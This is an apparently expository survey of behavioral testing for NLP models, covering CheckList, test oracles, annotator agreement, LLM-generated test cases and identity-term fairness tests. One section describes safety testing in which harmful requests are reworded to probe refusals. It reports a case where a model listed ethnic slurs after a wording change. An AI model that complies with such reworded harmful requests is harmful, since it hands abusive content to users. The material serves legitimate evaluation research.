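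About 90% of the failed sentiment tests involved inserted negations. Changing "The film is set in Paris" to "The film is not set in Paris" makes the review no more negative, so a test that expects a more negative score will fail even when the model is right. Ji and colleagues were comparing CheckList with their own tool, and they left out the tests that CheckList's users write by hand. The low figures therefore reflect the risk of applying edits without checking them more than the quality of CheckList's published suite.

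### Templates in other languages

The simplest way to adapt a test suite to another language is to translate its templates and word lists. Translators did this in 49 languages for *XTREME-R* (2021), a multilingual benchmark. Each language usually required translating about 550 words, from which the software generated 200 cases per test. Russian required 1,043 because some English templates needed several Russian versions.

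K, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Multilingual CheckList*, tried to automate the work. Their program fills an English template, sends the resulting sentences through machine translation, and looks for words that vary between the same neighbors in the translations. It turns those words into slots, which gives one or more templates in the new language. For Hindi, they compared this with three methods that involve people, assigning two software developers to each:

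| Method for Hindi sentiment tests | Minutes per template | Templates | Model's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write from scratch | 5.38 | 17 | 6.7% |
| Translate the English templates | 2.07 | 44.5 | 16.5% |
| Correct the automatic templates | 1.77 | 86 | 19.7% |
| Use the automatic templates as they are | 0 | 105 | 19.3% |

The developers had to edit heavily or remove about a third of the automatic templates. Some errors came from the translation, such as a Hindi version of "The service is poor" that used *garib*, which means short of money, not low in quality. Even so, the overall failure rate was nearly the same before and after correction. The rates differed more for individual capabilities. On the vocabulary tests in Gujarati, one of nine further languages, the failure rate was 39.1% with the automatic templates and 29.1% with the corrected ones.

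The first row of the table also shows how much the failure rate depends on the writer. All four methods covered the same five capabilities and tested the same model, but the model failed about three times as often with the corrected templates as with those written from scratch. The developers who started from scratch wrote few templates, although theirs reflected the local culture better, for example by using Indian names.

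Filling slots independently causes trouble in languages where words have to agree. In French, "grand" (tall) is correct for Julien, but Juliette needs "grande", and CheckList can only adjust the English "a" and "an". Hlavnova and Ruder (2023), in *Empowering Cross-lingual Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with Typological Features*, built a system called M2C that lets one slot depend on another:

`{first_name} est {adj.<first_name.GENDER>}`

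The tester supplies each adjective in its masculine and feminine forms, and M2C picks the one that matches the name. A separate tool can generate the forms, but its accuracy ranges from over 90% in many languages to 23% in Arabic. Hlavnova and Ruder therefore listed the forms by hand for their tests in 12 languages. They also tested features that a translated English suite would miss. For example, Swahili speakers count the hours from sunrise and sunset, so 11:30 in the morning is 5:30 in Swahili time. All the models they tested had difficulty with such expressions.

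### Which tools are still maintained

CheckList is still available, but its development has largely stopped. Ribeiro and colleagues released the latest packaged version, 0.0.11, in May 2021. The code last changed in January 2024, according to an April 2025 listing on ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source projects. The interactive displays work only in the classic version of Jupyter Notebook, a program for running code in a browser, not in its successor, JupyterLab.

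A newer package, checklist-plus, is a version of CheckList enhanced with large language models, according to its description. PyPI's *recent updates for checklist-plus* (2025) lists version 0.2.0, from September 2025, with a placeholder for the author's email address. The published test suites depend less on software maintenance, because a tester can run the suites' sentences through a model without the package.

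## Where the expected outputs come from

A published suite contains expected outputs as well as sentences, and somebody had to decide what those outputs should be. Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace the term "test oracle", for whatever makes this decision, to 1978. Their survey compares real oracles with an imaginary perfect one, the ground truth, which always gives the right answer and which nobody has except in trivial cases. If D(*a*) means that a real oracle accepts a behavior *a*, and G(*a*) means that the ground truth accepts it, a real oracle can have two good properties:

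`sound: D(a) ⇒ G(a)`

`complete: G(a) ⇒ D(a)`

A sound oracle accepts only correct behavior, so a tester can trust a pass. The rule in an invariance test isn't sound, because a program that always gives the same answer passes even when that answer is wrong. If an oracle accepts all correct behavior, it is complete, and a tester can trust a failure. A minimum functionality test with the wrong label isn't complete, because the right answer fails it, producing a false alarm.

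Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by the kind of oracle they dealt with. The largest group, 317, relied on a formal specification, an exact description of what the program should do. No such specification exists for the sentiment of a tweet. A crash is nearly always an error, so recognizing it as one takes no specification, but a classifier can return the wrong label without crashing. According to the survey, when no other source of expected outputs is adequate, the final source is a person who knows what to expect.

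### The author's judgment

In CheckList's minimum functionality tests, the person who writes the template usually also supplies the expected output. This takes little work, and it is hard to improve on for a sentence like "This was a good flight." But the writer has to be right, other speakers have to agree, and the label has to fit every sentence the template produces.

A single labeling error can therefore spoil a whole test. CheckList's test of asymmetric relations labeled pairs of questions such as "Is Rachel faithful to Christian?" and "Is Christian faithful to Rachel?" as duplicates, so a model that understood all the questions would have failed every case. Luz de Araujo and Roth corrected the label three years later for their own experiments. Someone may have copied the wrong label from the suite's matching test of symmetric relations, where "duplicates" is correct.

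A second oddity is that the results table Ribeiro and colleagues published gives the expected label "neg" for "Do I think that airline was exceptional? Yes.", which is plainly praise. This could be a misprint in the table or a mistake in the test cases. The failure rates suggest a misprint. BERT failed only 3.6% of the cases in this test and RoBERTa 3.0%, and both models almost never misjudged simple positive or negative sentences elsewhere in the suite. If all the positive sentences in the test had been labeled negative, both models should have failed far more often, though a few cases could still have wrong labels.

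The neutral sentences pose a different problem, because their labels are reasonable but don't suit every model. "The company is Australian." expresses no opinion, so few people would object to calling it neutral. The failure rate on these sentences was 0% for Microsoft's service, 4.8% for Amazon's and 7.6% for Google's, but 94.6% for BERT and 81.8% for RoBERTa.

To pass, these two-label models had to give a probability between 1/3 and 2/3, the range Ribeiro and colleagues counted as neutral, but neither model had been trained to give plain facts a middling probability. Ribeiro and colleagues also chose the limits of that range, and a wider one, such as 0.1 to 0.9, could only have lowered the failure rate or left it the same, with no change in the models.

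A buyer can learn from the 94.6% that this model will label almost any statement of fact as positive or negative, which is a good reason not to run it on ordinary tweets. The figure is poor evidence that BERT misunderstands "Australian", because the people who chose the training labels left out the correct answer, neutral.

### When an edit might matter

A metamorphic relation replaces individual labels with one general claim, such as that changing a place name doesn't change a text's sentiment. The tester applies this claim to thousands of texts without reading them.

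In one tweet that CheckList edits, the writer asks JetBlue to be the first airline to fly to Cuba, and the edit changes "Cuba" to "Canada". Airlines already fly to Canada, so a reader could take the new version as a joke or as sarcasm. Many travelers might also see "Diverted to Honolulu for the night" and "Diverted to Newark for the night" as different experiences. A tester can reply that the words express the same attitude in both versions and that a sentiment score shouldn't depend on what the model has learned about Newark. Both positions are reasonable, and the choice between them depends on whether the task is to judge the wording or to guess how the writer felt.

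This dispute affects how to read the failure rates. Google's service failed 20.8% of the place-name cases, Amazon's 14.8% and RoBERTa 6.4%. Some of those failures may be defensible changes of label, so 20.8% probably overstates Google's error rate. But every system's test included doubtful edits, so they don't easily explain why Google's service failed about three times as often as RoBERTa.

Two duplicate questions are expected to stop being duplicates when a place name changes in only one of them, but this rule has similar exceptions. It is reliable for "What is the population of England?" but less reliable for "What is the best way to learn Python in Bangalore?", since the advice would be much the same in Chennai. If the edit replaced "Holland" with "the Netherlands", most readers would still consider the questions duplicates. Changes to identity terms are harder to judge, because the output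 sometimes should change.

### Agreement among annotators

A tester can ask several people for labels, instead of relying on one author, and keep the labels they agree on. How much they agree depends on what the tester asks. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful. The first group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The other two answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", one with detailed guidelines and one with only a short definition.

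| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

`κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)`

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The raw agreement here was 73.9%, but a kappa of 0.20 implies that chance alone would have produced about 67%.

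People who received the short definition disagreed about as much as those who gave their personal feelings, and there was no systematic difference in which posts they disagreed about. A test author who labels a sentence "hateful" and supplies a one-line definition has therefore told readers little about what a correct system should do. The exception is a suite of clear cases, such as HateCheck, where annotators can agree closely with little guidance.

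Agreement also depends on who the annotators are. Röttger and colleagues cite studies in which non-Black annotators were more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and LGBTQ+ people and young adults were more likely to rate random comments as toxic. Three annotators who agree may have similar backgrounds, and a majority vote then makes their view the "correct" label even though people with other backgrounds might have disagreed.

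### One written rule or a record of disagreement

In what Röttger and colleagues call descriptive annotation, people give their own views, and the differences between them are kept as data. In prescriptive annotation, people apply a single view set out in guidelines. The researchers don't rank the two, but they argue that dataset builders should choose one. Otherwise, the dataset tends to be neither a usable survey of opinion nor a consistent application of one rule.

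A company that moderates posts needs prescriptive annotation because its moderators enforce a policy. These policies can be long. In 2021, a whistleblower shared 300 pages of guidelines for Facebook's moderators. When annotators following a written policy disagree, either someone misapplied a rule or the rule is unclear, and the policy's owner can fix both. Outsiders can also read the policy and object to it.

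The policy can still be wrong, or leave out the views of the people it affects. It also can't cover every case, and even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. If the guidelines don't mention a group's own use of a slur, for example, annotators have to use their own judgment.

*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators rarely record which guideline they applied to each example. It found one exception, a 2023 project on antisemitism in which annotators had to name the guideline behind each label. With such a record, the owner of a test suite could find and relabel the cases affected by a policy change without rechecking the whole suite.

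Descriptive labels are harder to use in a test. Röttger and colleagues note that capturing a representative spread of opinion takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item. One study they cite had 641 annotators for only 15 examples. A tester also can't tell from the labels whether a lone dissenting annotator holds a different view or made a mistake.

A model either passes or fails a behavioral test, so the tester needs a rule for which outputs pass. The rule can accept more than one answer. CheckList's "positive or neutral" label for "The food is not poor." allows two reasonable readings, and a tester with enough annotators could accept any label that a sizable minority chose. A single written rule seems better for moderation, because a company must act on each post. If annotators disagree about the sentiment of a tweet about Newark, it seems more honest to leave the tweet out of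 the failure rate and report the disagreement separately.

### Claims in a developer's documentation

Expected outputs can also come from the developer's documentation of what the system does. Barr and colleagues warn that such documentation is often partial and ambiguous, but developers are more likely to write it than a formal specification. For large language models, the main example is the system card, which a company publishes with a model to describe the model's behavior, limits and safety tests.

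In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) turned the system cards of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 into tests with a method they call LEST. They looked at self-harm and mental health, violent and harmful content, and bias. Software picked out 178 candidate statements, and three researchers decided by majority vote that 56 of them were safety claims.

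Only 29 of the 56 were claims that anyone could check by sending prompts to the model. Most of the others concerned internal behavior or test procedures that an outsider can't repeat. The researchers then checked which of 97 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, an existing collection, tested each claim rather than merely sharing its subject. They found at least one suitable request for 17 of the 29 claims.

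The expected output for a harmful request depends on the claim being tested. One system card says that models will "occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts", so a model that complies doesn't contradict the claim, however undesirable its response. LEST therefore treats refusal as the expected output only if at least two of the three researchers judge that a change from refusing to complying would be evidence against the claim. Eleven claims met this condition, and nine of those had a suitable request.

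The researchers agreed less on this decision than on any other in the study (kappa 0.457), and their opening example shows why. According to the Claude card, the model sometimes declines to answer questions it could have answered on a multiple-choice test of social bias, but this doesn't lead to unfair or stereotyped outputs. LEST pairs this claim with requests for ethnic slurs. Claude refused to list slurs against one group but listed them for another when the wording changed, and did so again in four repeat runs. Moshood and colleagues count this as a counterexample. The inconsistency is real and worth reporting, but its link to the claim is weak. The claim was about answers to the multiple-choice test, so the expected output came as much from the researchers' reading of the card as from Anthropic's text.

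Tests of this kind also depend on how much a developer chooses to claim, and vaguer statements are harder to contradict. The Claude card yielded 20 testable claims and the GPT-5.5 card yielded nine, only one of which could be tested by checking for refusals with the available requests. LEST reports a claim as "not covered" if it had no suitable request, and as "no counterexample observed" if the tests did not contradict it.

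### Measuring false alarms

Whatever the source of the expectation, some failures will be the test's fault. The usual way to measure this is to have people examine the reported failures and calculate the tester's precision:

`precision = confirmed bugs / reported bugs`

Ji and colleagues compared a tool called NLPLego with CheckList's automatic edits. NLPLego reduces a sentence to its core, such as "Downtown Jacksonville was ravaged by a fire", then puts phrases like "On May 3" back one at a time, sometimes with substituted words. Each task has its own rule for the expected results, and the sentiment rule is the same as in CheckList's tests with added phrases. Two of the eight student judges reviewed each bug the group checked, and the whole group discussed disputed cases.

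The reported precision was about 95.7%, on models such as RoBERTa and ERNIE 2.0 that are now several generations old. That figure matches an unweighted average over six combinations of task and model, although one combination had 640 confirmed bugs and another had about 135,000. Nearly all the confirmed bugs came from the duplicate-question task, where precision was 92.7%, so 95.7% somewhat overstates the precision for most of what the tool found. The tool reported 282,591 bugs on that task, of which about 20,700 were false alarms, an estimate based on a sample because the judges couldn't read that many reports.

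Many of the false alarms came from edits that did not affect meaning in the way the test assumed. Replacing a word with a synonym turned "to date" into "to appointment". In another case, the tool added "(commercial pilot program)" after the abbreviation CPL and treated the result as a question with a different meaning. In reading comprehension, 55% of the false alarms occurred because the edit changed the passage's meaning and therefore the correct answer. In another 9%, the model's answer was correct but missing from the list of accepted answers.

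Precision, the share of reported failures that are real, depends on the model as well as the test suite. Suppose 50 of 1,000 test cases have a wrong expected output, and a model answers all 50 correctly, so they are counted as failures. If the model also gets 20% of the other 950 cases wrong, it has 190 real failures and precision is 79%. If a better model also answers those 50 correctly but gets only 2% of the others wrong, it has 19 real failures, and precision on the same suite falls to 28%.

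In LEST, human reviewers confirmed few of the failures that automated classifiers flagged. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each refused more than 95% of the original requests. Moshood and colleagues then made 1,836 edited versions, using methods such as substituting words, paraphrasing and changing the group mentioned. Three automated classifiers voted on whether each response was a refusal. They flagged 312 cases in which a model appeared to refuse the original but comply with the edited version. Human reviewers confirmed 19 of these, or 6.1%.

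In 159 of the 312 flagged cases, the reviewers decided that the edited request had lost its harmful intent, so answering it wasn't a failure. In many others, they judged that the model hadn't really complied. The researchers had also checked a general sample of 150 edited requests, and 89.3% of those kept the original intent, compared with 28.2% of the flagged cases. A check on a random sample of test cases can therefore look reassuring even when most of the reported failures are false, because a model that refuses harmful requests will mainly answer the ones that an edit has made harmless.

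Repeating the test doesn't remove these errors. When the researchers ran the flagged prompts four more times, the classifiers again labeled about 80% of the responses as compliance. The 19 confirmed cases still contradicted six of the nine claims that the researchers could test by checking for refusals, including the disputed one about bias. Reviewers looked only at responses that the classifiers had flagged, so the number of real failures that the classifiers missed is unknown.

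## Test cases written by language models

Testers who use templates have to think of each sentence pattern, and those who edit real text often have to write code. A language model can remove much of this work by writing new test sentences from a few examples or an instruction. But the model can also get the expected output wrong, so tools that use this approach differ mainly in how they check the test cases.

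### AdaTest's testing loop

Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, introduced AdaTest, a tool in which a person and a language model build a test suite together. Ribeiro had also led the work on CheckList. An AdaTest test is an input with an expectation, which can be as loose as "not negative", and each test has a failure score. For "not negative", the score is the probability that the model being tested gives to the negative label. One round works as follows:

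1. The person opens a topic, such as negated positive statements, that already holds a few tests.
2. AdaTest puts seven of the tests into a prompt as a list, and GPT-3 continues the list with a new item. AdaTest typically collects 25 to 150 such items.
3. AdaTest runs the model being tested on every new item and ranks the items by failure score.
4. The person reads the top few, accepts those that are valid and on topic, and may sort them into subtopics.
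5. The next prompt draws on the accepted tests and favors those with high scores.

One user began with "This is not good", which a sentiment model gave a 0 probability of being positive. The user then accepted three suggested complaints in turn. The probability was 0.28 for one about pizza, 0.60 for one about Thai escargot and 0.94 for "I didn't think the eggs were very good". The pizza complaint was not a failure, but it helped steer the suggestions toward the other two, which were failures.

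The ranking also brings bad test cases to the top. For a topic with the expectation "not negative", GPT-3 suggested "I am tired of being silenced", which is a complaint. A model that correctly labels it negative appears to fail, so the sentence ranks high until the person rejects it. Many of the failures LEST flagged were false for the same reason. Ribeiro and Lundberg argue that GPT-3 only has to be accurate enough for a reasonable share of the top suggestions to be valid. They don't report that share.

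The suggestions can also become repetitive. When AdaTest chooses tests for the prompt, it adds random noise to their scores, skips each test with a probability of 25%, and penalizes tests that resemble one it has already chosen. It also requests one new item at a time, because the items in a long list tend to converge on a single topic.

### Fixing and retesting

AdaTest's outer loop repairs the model. Once the user has found enough failures, they fine-tune the model on the tests and run the testing loop again on the new version. Retesting is necessary because a fix often overcorrects. Ribeiro and Lundberg fine-tuned a RoBERTa sentiment model on tests that included neutral statements about immigration. The new version often also classified strong opinions, such as "I oppose the Muslim ban", as neutral. The next round of testing revealed these errors, and the user added them to the training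 examples.

Ribeiro and Lundberg trained one model to detect duplicate questions using CheckList cases from six topics, and another using AdaTest tests for the same topics, collected over about three rounds per topic. They then tested both on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs with scrambled words from a different source. Accuracy was 44.4% before this training, 32.9% after training on the CheckList cases and 53.8% after training on the AdaTest tests. GPT-3's more varied sentences may explain part of the gain. But models trained only on first-round AdaTest tests also tended to get worse on other topics, so the repeated rounds of testing probably helped too.

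### Five to ten times more bugs

The claim that AdaTest makes people 5 to 10 times more effective at finding bugs comes from the first two studies in this table:

| Testers | System tested | Compared with | Failures found with AdaTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people with a background in machine learning and language processing | Microsoft's sentiment service; GPT-2 completing text | CheckList | About 5 times as many per minute |
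| 24 people with no technical background | Perspective, a toxicity detector | An improved version of Dynabench, where people write inputs to fool a model | About 10 times as many per minute |
| 1 bilingual speaker | A commercial translation system | An interface like Dynabench | 32 against 4 |
| The same speaker | A commercial system that labels names | An interface like Dynabench | 16 against 0 |

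The ten experts had eight minutes per task and started each task with four tests that the model passed. Ribeiro and Lundberg built a matching web interface for CheckList and randomized which tool came first. A participant found fewer failures with AdaTest than with CheckList only once, and the difference was one test.

CheckList had already covered some of the topics. On those, Microsoft's service had failed 4% of one published test and 0% of another, yet the participants found many failures. For example, the service labeled "I really liked this place" positive but "I really like this place" neutral, an error that a template written only in the past tense would have missed.

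Ribeiro and Lundberg removed invalid tests and near-duplicates, then counted failing sentences rather than separate faults in the model. AdaTest looks for variations on failures it has already found, so one fault can produce many failing sentences. The result is therefore better described as five times as many failing sentences. It also isn't a failure rate, because the person mainly sees sentences the model is most likely to get wrong.

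The tenfold result is less certain because the participants had already had some practice on each topic, using the other interface for five minutes before they used AdaTest for ten. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice improved results by at most 2.5 times, which would still leave at least a fourfold improvement from AdaTest.

Twelve progressives and twelve conservatives looked for acceptable political statements that Perspective classified as toxic. Each participant wrote statements for their own side and, in role-play, for the other. Six other raters then judged whether they could see themselves appropriately posting the statements written for their side. They approved statements twice as often when the tester actually held that political view, so the suite still depended on who chose the tests, even though GPT-3 suggested them.

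### What auditors needed from the tool

Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) argue in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* that AdaTest gave people too little control. After providing the first tests, users could only ask for similar ones, without knowing what GPT-3 would treat as similar. Their extended version, AdaTest++, adds a box for direct requests, a visible tree of topics with counts of passes and failures, and a "Not sure" label for doubtful outputs.

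Rastogi and colleagues then watched six researchers, who had each studied algorithms' effects on society for more than seven years, test a sentiment model. The researchers often began with known weaknesses, such as sarcasm or stereotypes. When they found a failure, they tried to explain it and tested the explanation. After the model labeled "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" positive, one researcher guessed that it would misjudge any sentence with a happy first half and an unhappy second half. Rastogi's team turned these strategies into five fill-in prompts for less experienced users. Users can fill in one of these prompts to request sentences that match a pattern, such as "The employee gives their best effort but" followed by a slightly negative remark.

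Six industry practitioners each used the resulting tool for half an hour. Three tested Microsoft's sentiment service for bias, and three tested a question-answering bot built on GPT-3. They found 0.83 failures per minute on average, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much any of the additions helped.

Its observations about the testers are more useful. Two who suspected the bot was bad at arithmetic didn't save the questions it got right. Another asked for sentences showing bias against Mormons but not for unbiased sentences about them, so there was no way to tell whether the word "Mormon" had caused the failures. Ranking likely failures first probably makes this confirmation bias worse.

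People also used the "Not sure" label more for free-text answers. They applied it to about 13% of the saved tests for the bot, compared with 3% for the sentiment service. One answer they labeled this way was that the Alps are the most popular place for a skiing vacation.

### Listing what to test

AdaTest can suggest new topics, but its users mostly explore outward from the failures they have already found. Yang, Rustogi and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Testers' Biases*, built a tool called Weaver to suggest things they might forget. The tester enters a seed concept, such as "online toxicity". Weaver asks a language model about it using 25 relations, such as its types, its motives and where it occurs, and then asks the same about each answer. This produces far too many concepts to read, so Weaver first shows a set *G*′ of ten, chosen to make this sum large:

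`w_E(G′) + α · w_V(G′)`

*w*_E measures how different the ten concepts are from one another, and *w*_V measures how relevant they are to the seed. A higher α gives more weight to relevance.

Yang and colleagues compared the concepts Weaver generated for four tasks with lists that people had compiled, which averaged 144 concepts per task. Weaver's lists included 90.6% of those concepts. Most of the missing concepts were very specific, such as "old photo" for hateful memes, or combined two ideas, such as fossil fuel use in developing countries. The researchers also checked 200 of Weaver's links between concepts and judged 80.5% of them valid.

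Twenty graduate students then tested how well ChatGPT could tell whether a text supports or opposes feminism in one task and action on climate change in the other. Each student did one task with Weaver and one without it, and had AdaTest's suggestions in both. With Weaver, they identified 57.6% more concepts worth testing, and these covered 47.7% more groups of related concepts. But they found about 11 failing tests either way. Yang and colleagues expect that in longer sessions Weaver's users would find more failing tests than people without it, who would run out of ideas. That is plausible, but the sessions were too short to show it.

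Weaver can also narrow a tester's attention. Its users rarely explored topics such as women in science and engineering, which people without it covered more often. Yang and colleagues suggest that users may have focused too much on the tool's recommendations.

### Generating cases without a tester

*Automatic Generation of Behavioral Test Cases For Natural Language Processing*, by a team mostly from the bank Wells Fargo, starts from existing data instead of examples written by a person. The team grouped Amazon reviews into five clusters by meaning and picked ten representative reviews from each, avoiding near-copies. It then asked Llama 2 to turn each review into about four one-sentence test cases. The classifier being tested has to label each sentence positive or negative.

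The team had Llama 2 label each new sentence separately. Copying the label of the original review would be quicker, but it fails for mixed reviews. If a customer likes a toy but rates it negatively because of the price, Llama 2 may produce "The quality of the toy is pretty good!", which would then be labeled negative. The team checked Llama 2's labels by hand and found ten errors, which would be 5% of one set of 200 cases or about 1% of all six sets the team made. Most of the ten sentences mixed praise and complaint, and the team removed all ten.

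The number of duplicate cases varied more. The team ran the process three times each on the training and test reviews, with different random seeds. Removing duplicates from the combined runs reduced the cases from 583 to 558 (4%) for the training reviews and from 596 to 474 (20%) for the test reviews. Three runs may therefore provide less than three times as much evidence as one.

The cases also revealed little about the strongest classifier, BERT, which scored 95.8% on ordinary held-out reviews and 96.0% on the cases generated from them. They did expose some weaknesses in a simpler classifier, logistic regression, whose score fell from 92.8% to 86.4%. But the cases came from reviews chosen as typical of their cluster. The team also grouped the cases by subject, such as music or toy quality, rather than by skills such as negation, so they are closer to a second held-out set than to CheckList's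 minimum functionality tests.

*AutoTestForge* leaves even more to the software. A large language model writes a sentence structure, a template, its word lists and a label, and returns only templates that it rates at least 9.5 out of 10 for fluency. CheckList's software fills in the templates, and RoBERTa replaces some words to add variety. Five smaller models then vote on each case:

| Models that agree with the assigned label | What happens to the case |
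|---|---|
| 5 | The software discards it as too easy |
| 3 or 4 | The software keeps it |
| 0, 1 or 2 | GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrites it, and the software keeps the new version |

The software then makes more versions by swapping in related words, adding identity terms, introducing typos and running automated attacks designed to fool a classifier. The five models then take a final vote, and the software keeps every case where at least one of them disagrees with the label.

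This last rule is a serious weakness because it keeps cases where all five models disagree with the assigned label, and some of those labels will be wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 cases are mislabeled, and all five models agree with the assigned label on 800 of the others. Discarding those 800 raises the share of mislabeled cases from 5% to 25%. If a model passed all 800, discarding them also multiplies its failure rate by five, although its number of failures hasn't changed.

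*AutoTestForge* reports an average failure rate of 30.9% on its sentiment tests, compared with 16.0% on CheckList's. The filter makes this a poor comparison, especially since four of the eight small models tested on the two tasks were also voters. The filter keeps every test that a voter got wrong but removes many that it got right.

The extra edits also raised the share of cases from fully model-written templates that an automatic classifier rated as low-quality writing, from 0.7% to 31.9%. A low rating doesn't necessarily mean a case is invalid, since typos are supposed to make a sentence look worse. But some edits can also change the expected answer, as when "delicious" becomes "acceptable" in a positive sentence about food.

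### Shared blind spots

A generator that learned from much the same text as the model being tested may rarely produce the sentences that model gets wrong. The question-answering bot in the AdaTest++ study tests this directly, because GPT-3 both suggested the questions and answered them. The three testers still found 64% of the bot's failures with GPT-3's help, compared with 80% for the sentiment service, which used a different model. The lower figure is consistent with the concern, but the tasks also differed and only three people did each.

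A model can write questions that it answers incorrectly, because writing a question often takes less knowledge than answering it. When a tester asked for proof that the Earth is round, the bot replied that there was no scientific proof. The tester could recognize the error, but if GPT-3 had also supplied the expected answers, they might have contained the same error and the test would have missed it.

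*AutoTestForge* compares templates written by people with templates written by language models. The table shows average failure rates for GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two Llama 3 models. The similarity task is to decide whether two texts mean the same thing. (The paper's own similarity averages leave out the smallest model, which the table includes.)

| Task | Version | Templates by people | Templates by language models |
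|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Before extra edits | 10.2% | 7.8% |
| Sentiment | After extra edits | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Similarity | Before extra edits | 27.7% | 26.6% |
| Similarity | After extra edits | 34.5% | 38.4% |

The paper concludes that templates written by people expose errors in large language models better than model-written ones do, probably because model-written templates are closer to the text such models learned from. The sentiment results support this, but the similarity results don't. GPT-4o also failed more of the model-written cases before the extra edits, by 10.9% to 2.2% on sentiment and 27.7% to 6.5% on similarity. Wrong labels could account for some of these differences, since the set with the higher failure rate may have more labeling errors.

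Shared labeling errors are a clearer problem. In the Amazon study, Llama 2 struggled with sentences that mixed praise and complaint, and the team removed them. These were probably among the hardest sentences for the classifiers too. In *AutoTestForge*, if three of the five voting models make the same mistake, GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrites a correctly labeled case and may remove what made it difficult. All five are fine-tuned from BERT, RoBERTa or a similar model, so they could easily make the same mistakes.

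The Amazon team proposes having several large language models label each case and check one another's labels. This would catch errors that only one model makes, but not errors they all share. Finding shared errors would also require people to label a sample of the cases on which the models agree.

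## Swapping identity terms to test fairness

An invariance test can replace one identity term, a word that names a social group, with another to check whether a classifier treats the groups alike. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) did this with a model that estimates how likely an internet comment is to be toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave a discussion. "Some people are gay" scored 0.98, while "Some people are straight" scored 0.02.

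They named the property this model lacks counterfactual token fairness. "Counterfactual" refers to the score the sentence would have received if it had mentioned a different group, and "token" to the word that changes. Let *A* be a list of identity terms and f(*x*) the model's score for a text *x*. For two terms *a* and *a*′, the substitution function Φ replaces every *a* in the text with *a*′ and every *a*′ with *a*, and returns nothing if the text contains neither. Φ(*x*) is the set of versions that all the pairs in *A* produce. With a tolerance of ε, the model is fair in this sense if:

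`|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for every text x and every x′ in Φ(x)`

One bad swap is enough to break this rule, so Garg and colleagues also report an average:

`gap(x) = average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over all x′ in Φ(x)`

The gap for a dataset is the average over all texts that have at least one swap. Suppose the list has only three terms, "gay", "straight" and "Muslim". The model's published scores for "Some people are ..." give these gaps:

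| Term in the original | Score | Differences after the two swaps | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 0.98 | 0.96 and 0.52 | 0.74 |
| straight | 0.02 | 0.96 and 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Muslim | 0.46 | 0.52 and 0.44 | 0.48 |

The model would pass only with a tolerance of at least 0.96. Measuring the gap also reveals differences that comparing labels would miss. If scores above 0.5 count as toxic, "straight" and "Muslim" are both labeled non-toxic, although their scores are 0.44 apart. That difference matters on a site that uses the scores to decide which comments its moderators read first.

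### Equal error rates are a different requirement

Equality of odds, a common alternative to swapping identity terms, requires a classifier to label toxic comments correctly at the same rate whichever group they mention, and likewise for non-toxic comments. Garg and colleagues point out that a model can meet this requirement and completely fail the swap test, or the reverse.

Suppose every comment in a test set that mentions gay people is about weddings, and every comment that mentions Muslims is about holidays. A model that labels them all correctly has an error rate of zero for both groups. It might still label a harmless comment about a Muslim wedding as toxic, but the test set has no such comment unless one is created by replacing "gay" with "Muslim" in a wedding comment.

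Suppose another model ignores identity terms and labels any comment containing "hate" as toxic, so its gap is zero. If the word appears in 30% of harmless comments about Muslims, such as "I hate how people here treat Muslims", but in only 5% of harmless comments about Christians, the model still wrongly flags harmless comments about Muslims six times as often.

### Swaps that should change the score

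"That's so gay" is a common insult online, unlike "That's so straight." A model that gave both the same score would either miss the insult or flag a harmless remark. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals and warn that requiring equal scores for them can hurt the more vulnerable group.

Their remedy is to measure toxic and non-toxic comments separately and focus on the non-toxic ones. A comment that is toxic only because of the group it names will become harmless under most swaps, so its score should change. Most swaps leave a harmless comment harmless, though there are exceptions, such as "black power" becoming "white power". The remedy also requires someone to label the comments, which invariance tests normally avoid.

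When identity terms are swapped in a toxic comment, the expected output depends on the content policy. Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* that a fair model should rate "All Moroccans are troublemakers" and "All Dutch are troublemakers" as equally hateful. This expectation fits a policy that bans attacks on any nationality. A policy written to protect minorities could reasonably treat the first sentence as worse in the Netherlands, and the test would then need a different expected output.

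Bauer and colleagues also tried an automatic filter from earlier work, which keeps a swap only if a language model finds the new sentence at least as probable as the old one. In a sentence saying that all Moroccans should go back to their country, the filter should accept "Turks" as a replacement but reject "Germans". But it also accepted swaps that produced ungrammatical Dutch, and one that changed "coming out as female" to "coming out as young".

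### Three ways to repair a model

Garg and colleagues tried three repairs on models trained with about 160,000 Wikipedia comments:

- Blindness replaces every listed identity term with the same placeholder.
- Counterfactual augmentation adds swapped copies of the training comments, each with the original's label.
- Counterfactual logit pairing penalizes the model during training when a swap changes its output.

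The third method adds a term to the training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

`loss = Σ J(f(x), y) + λ · Σ average of |g(x) − g(x′)|`

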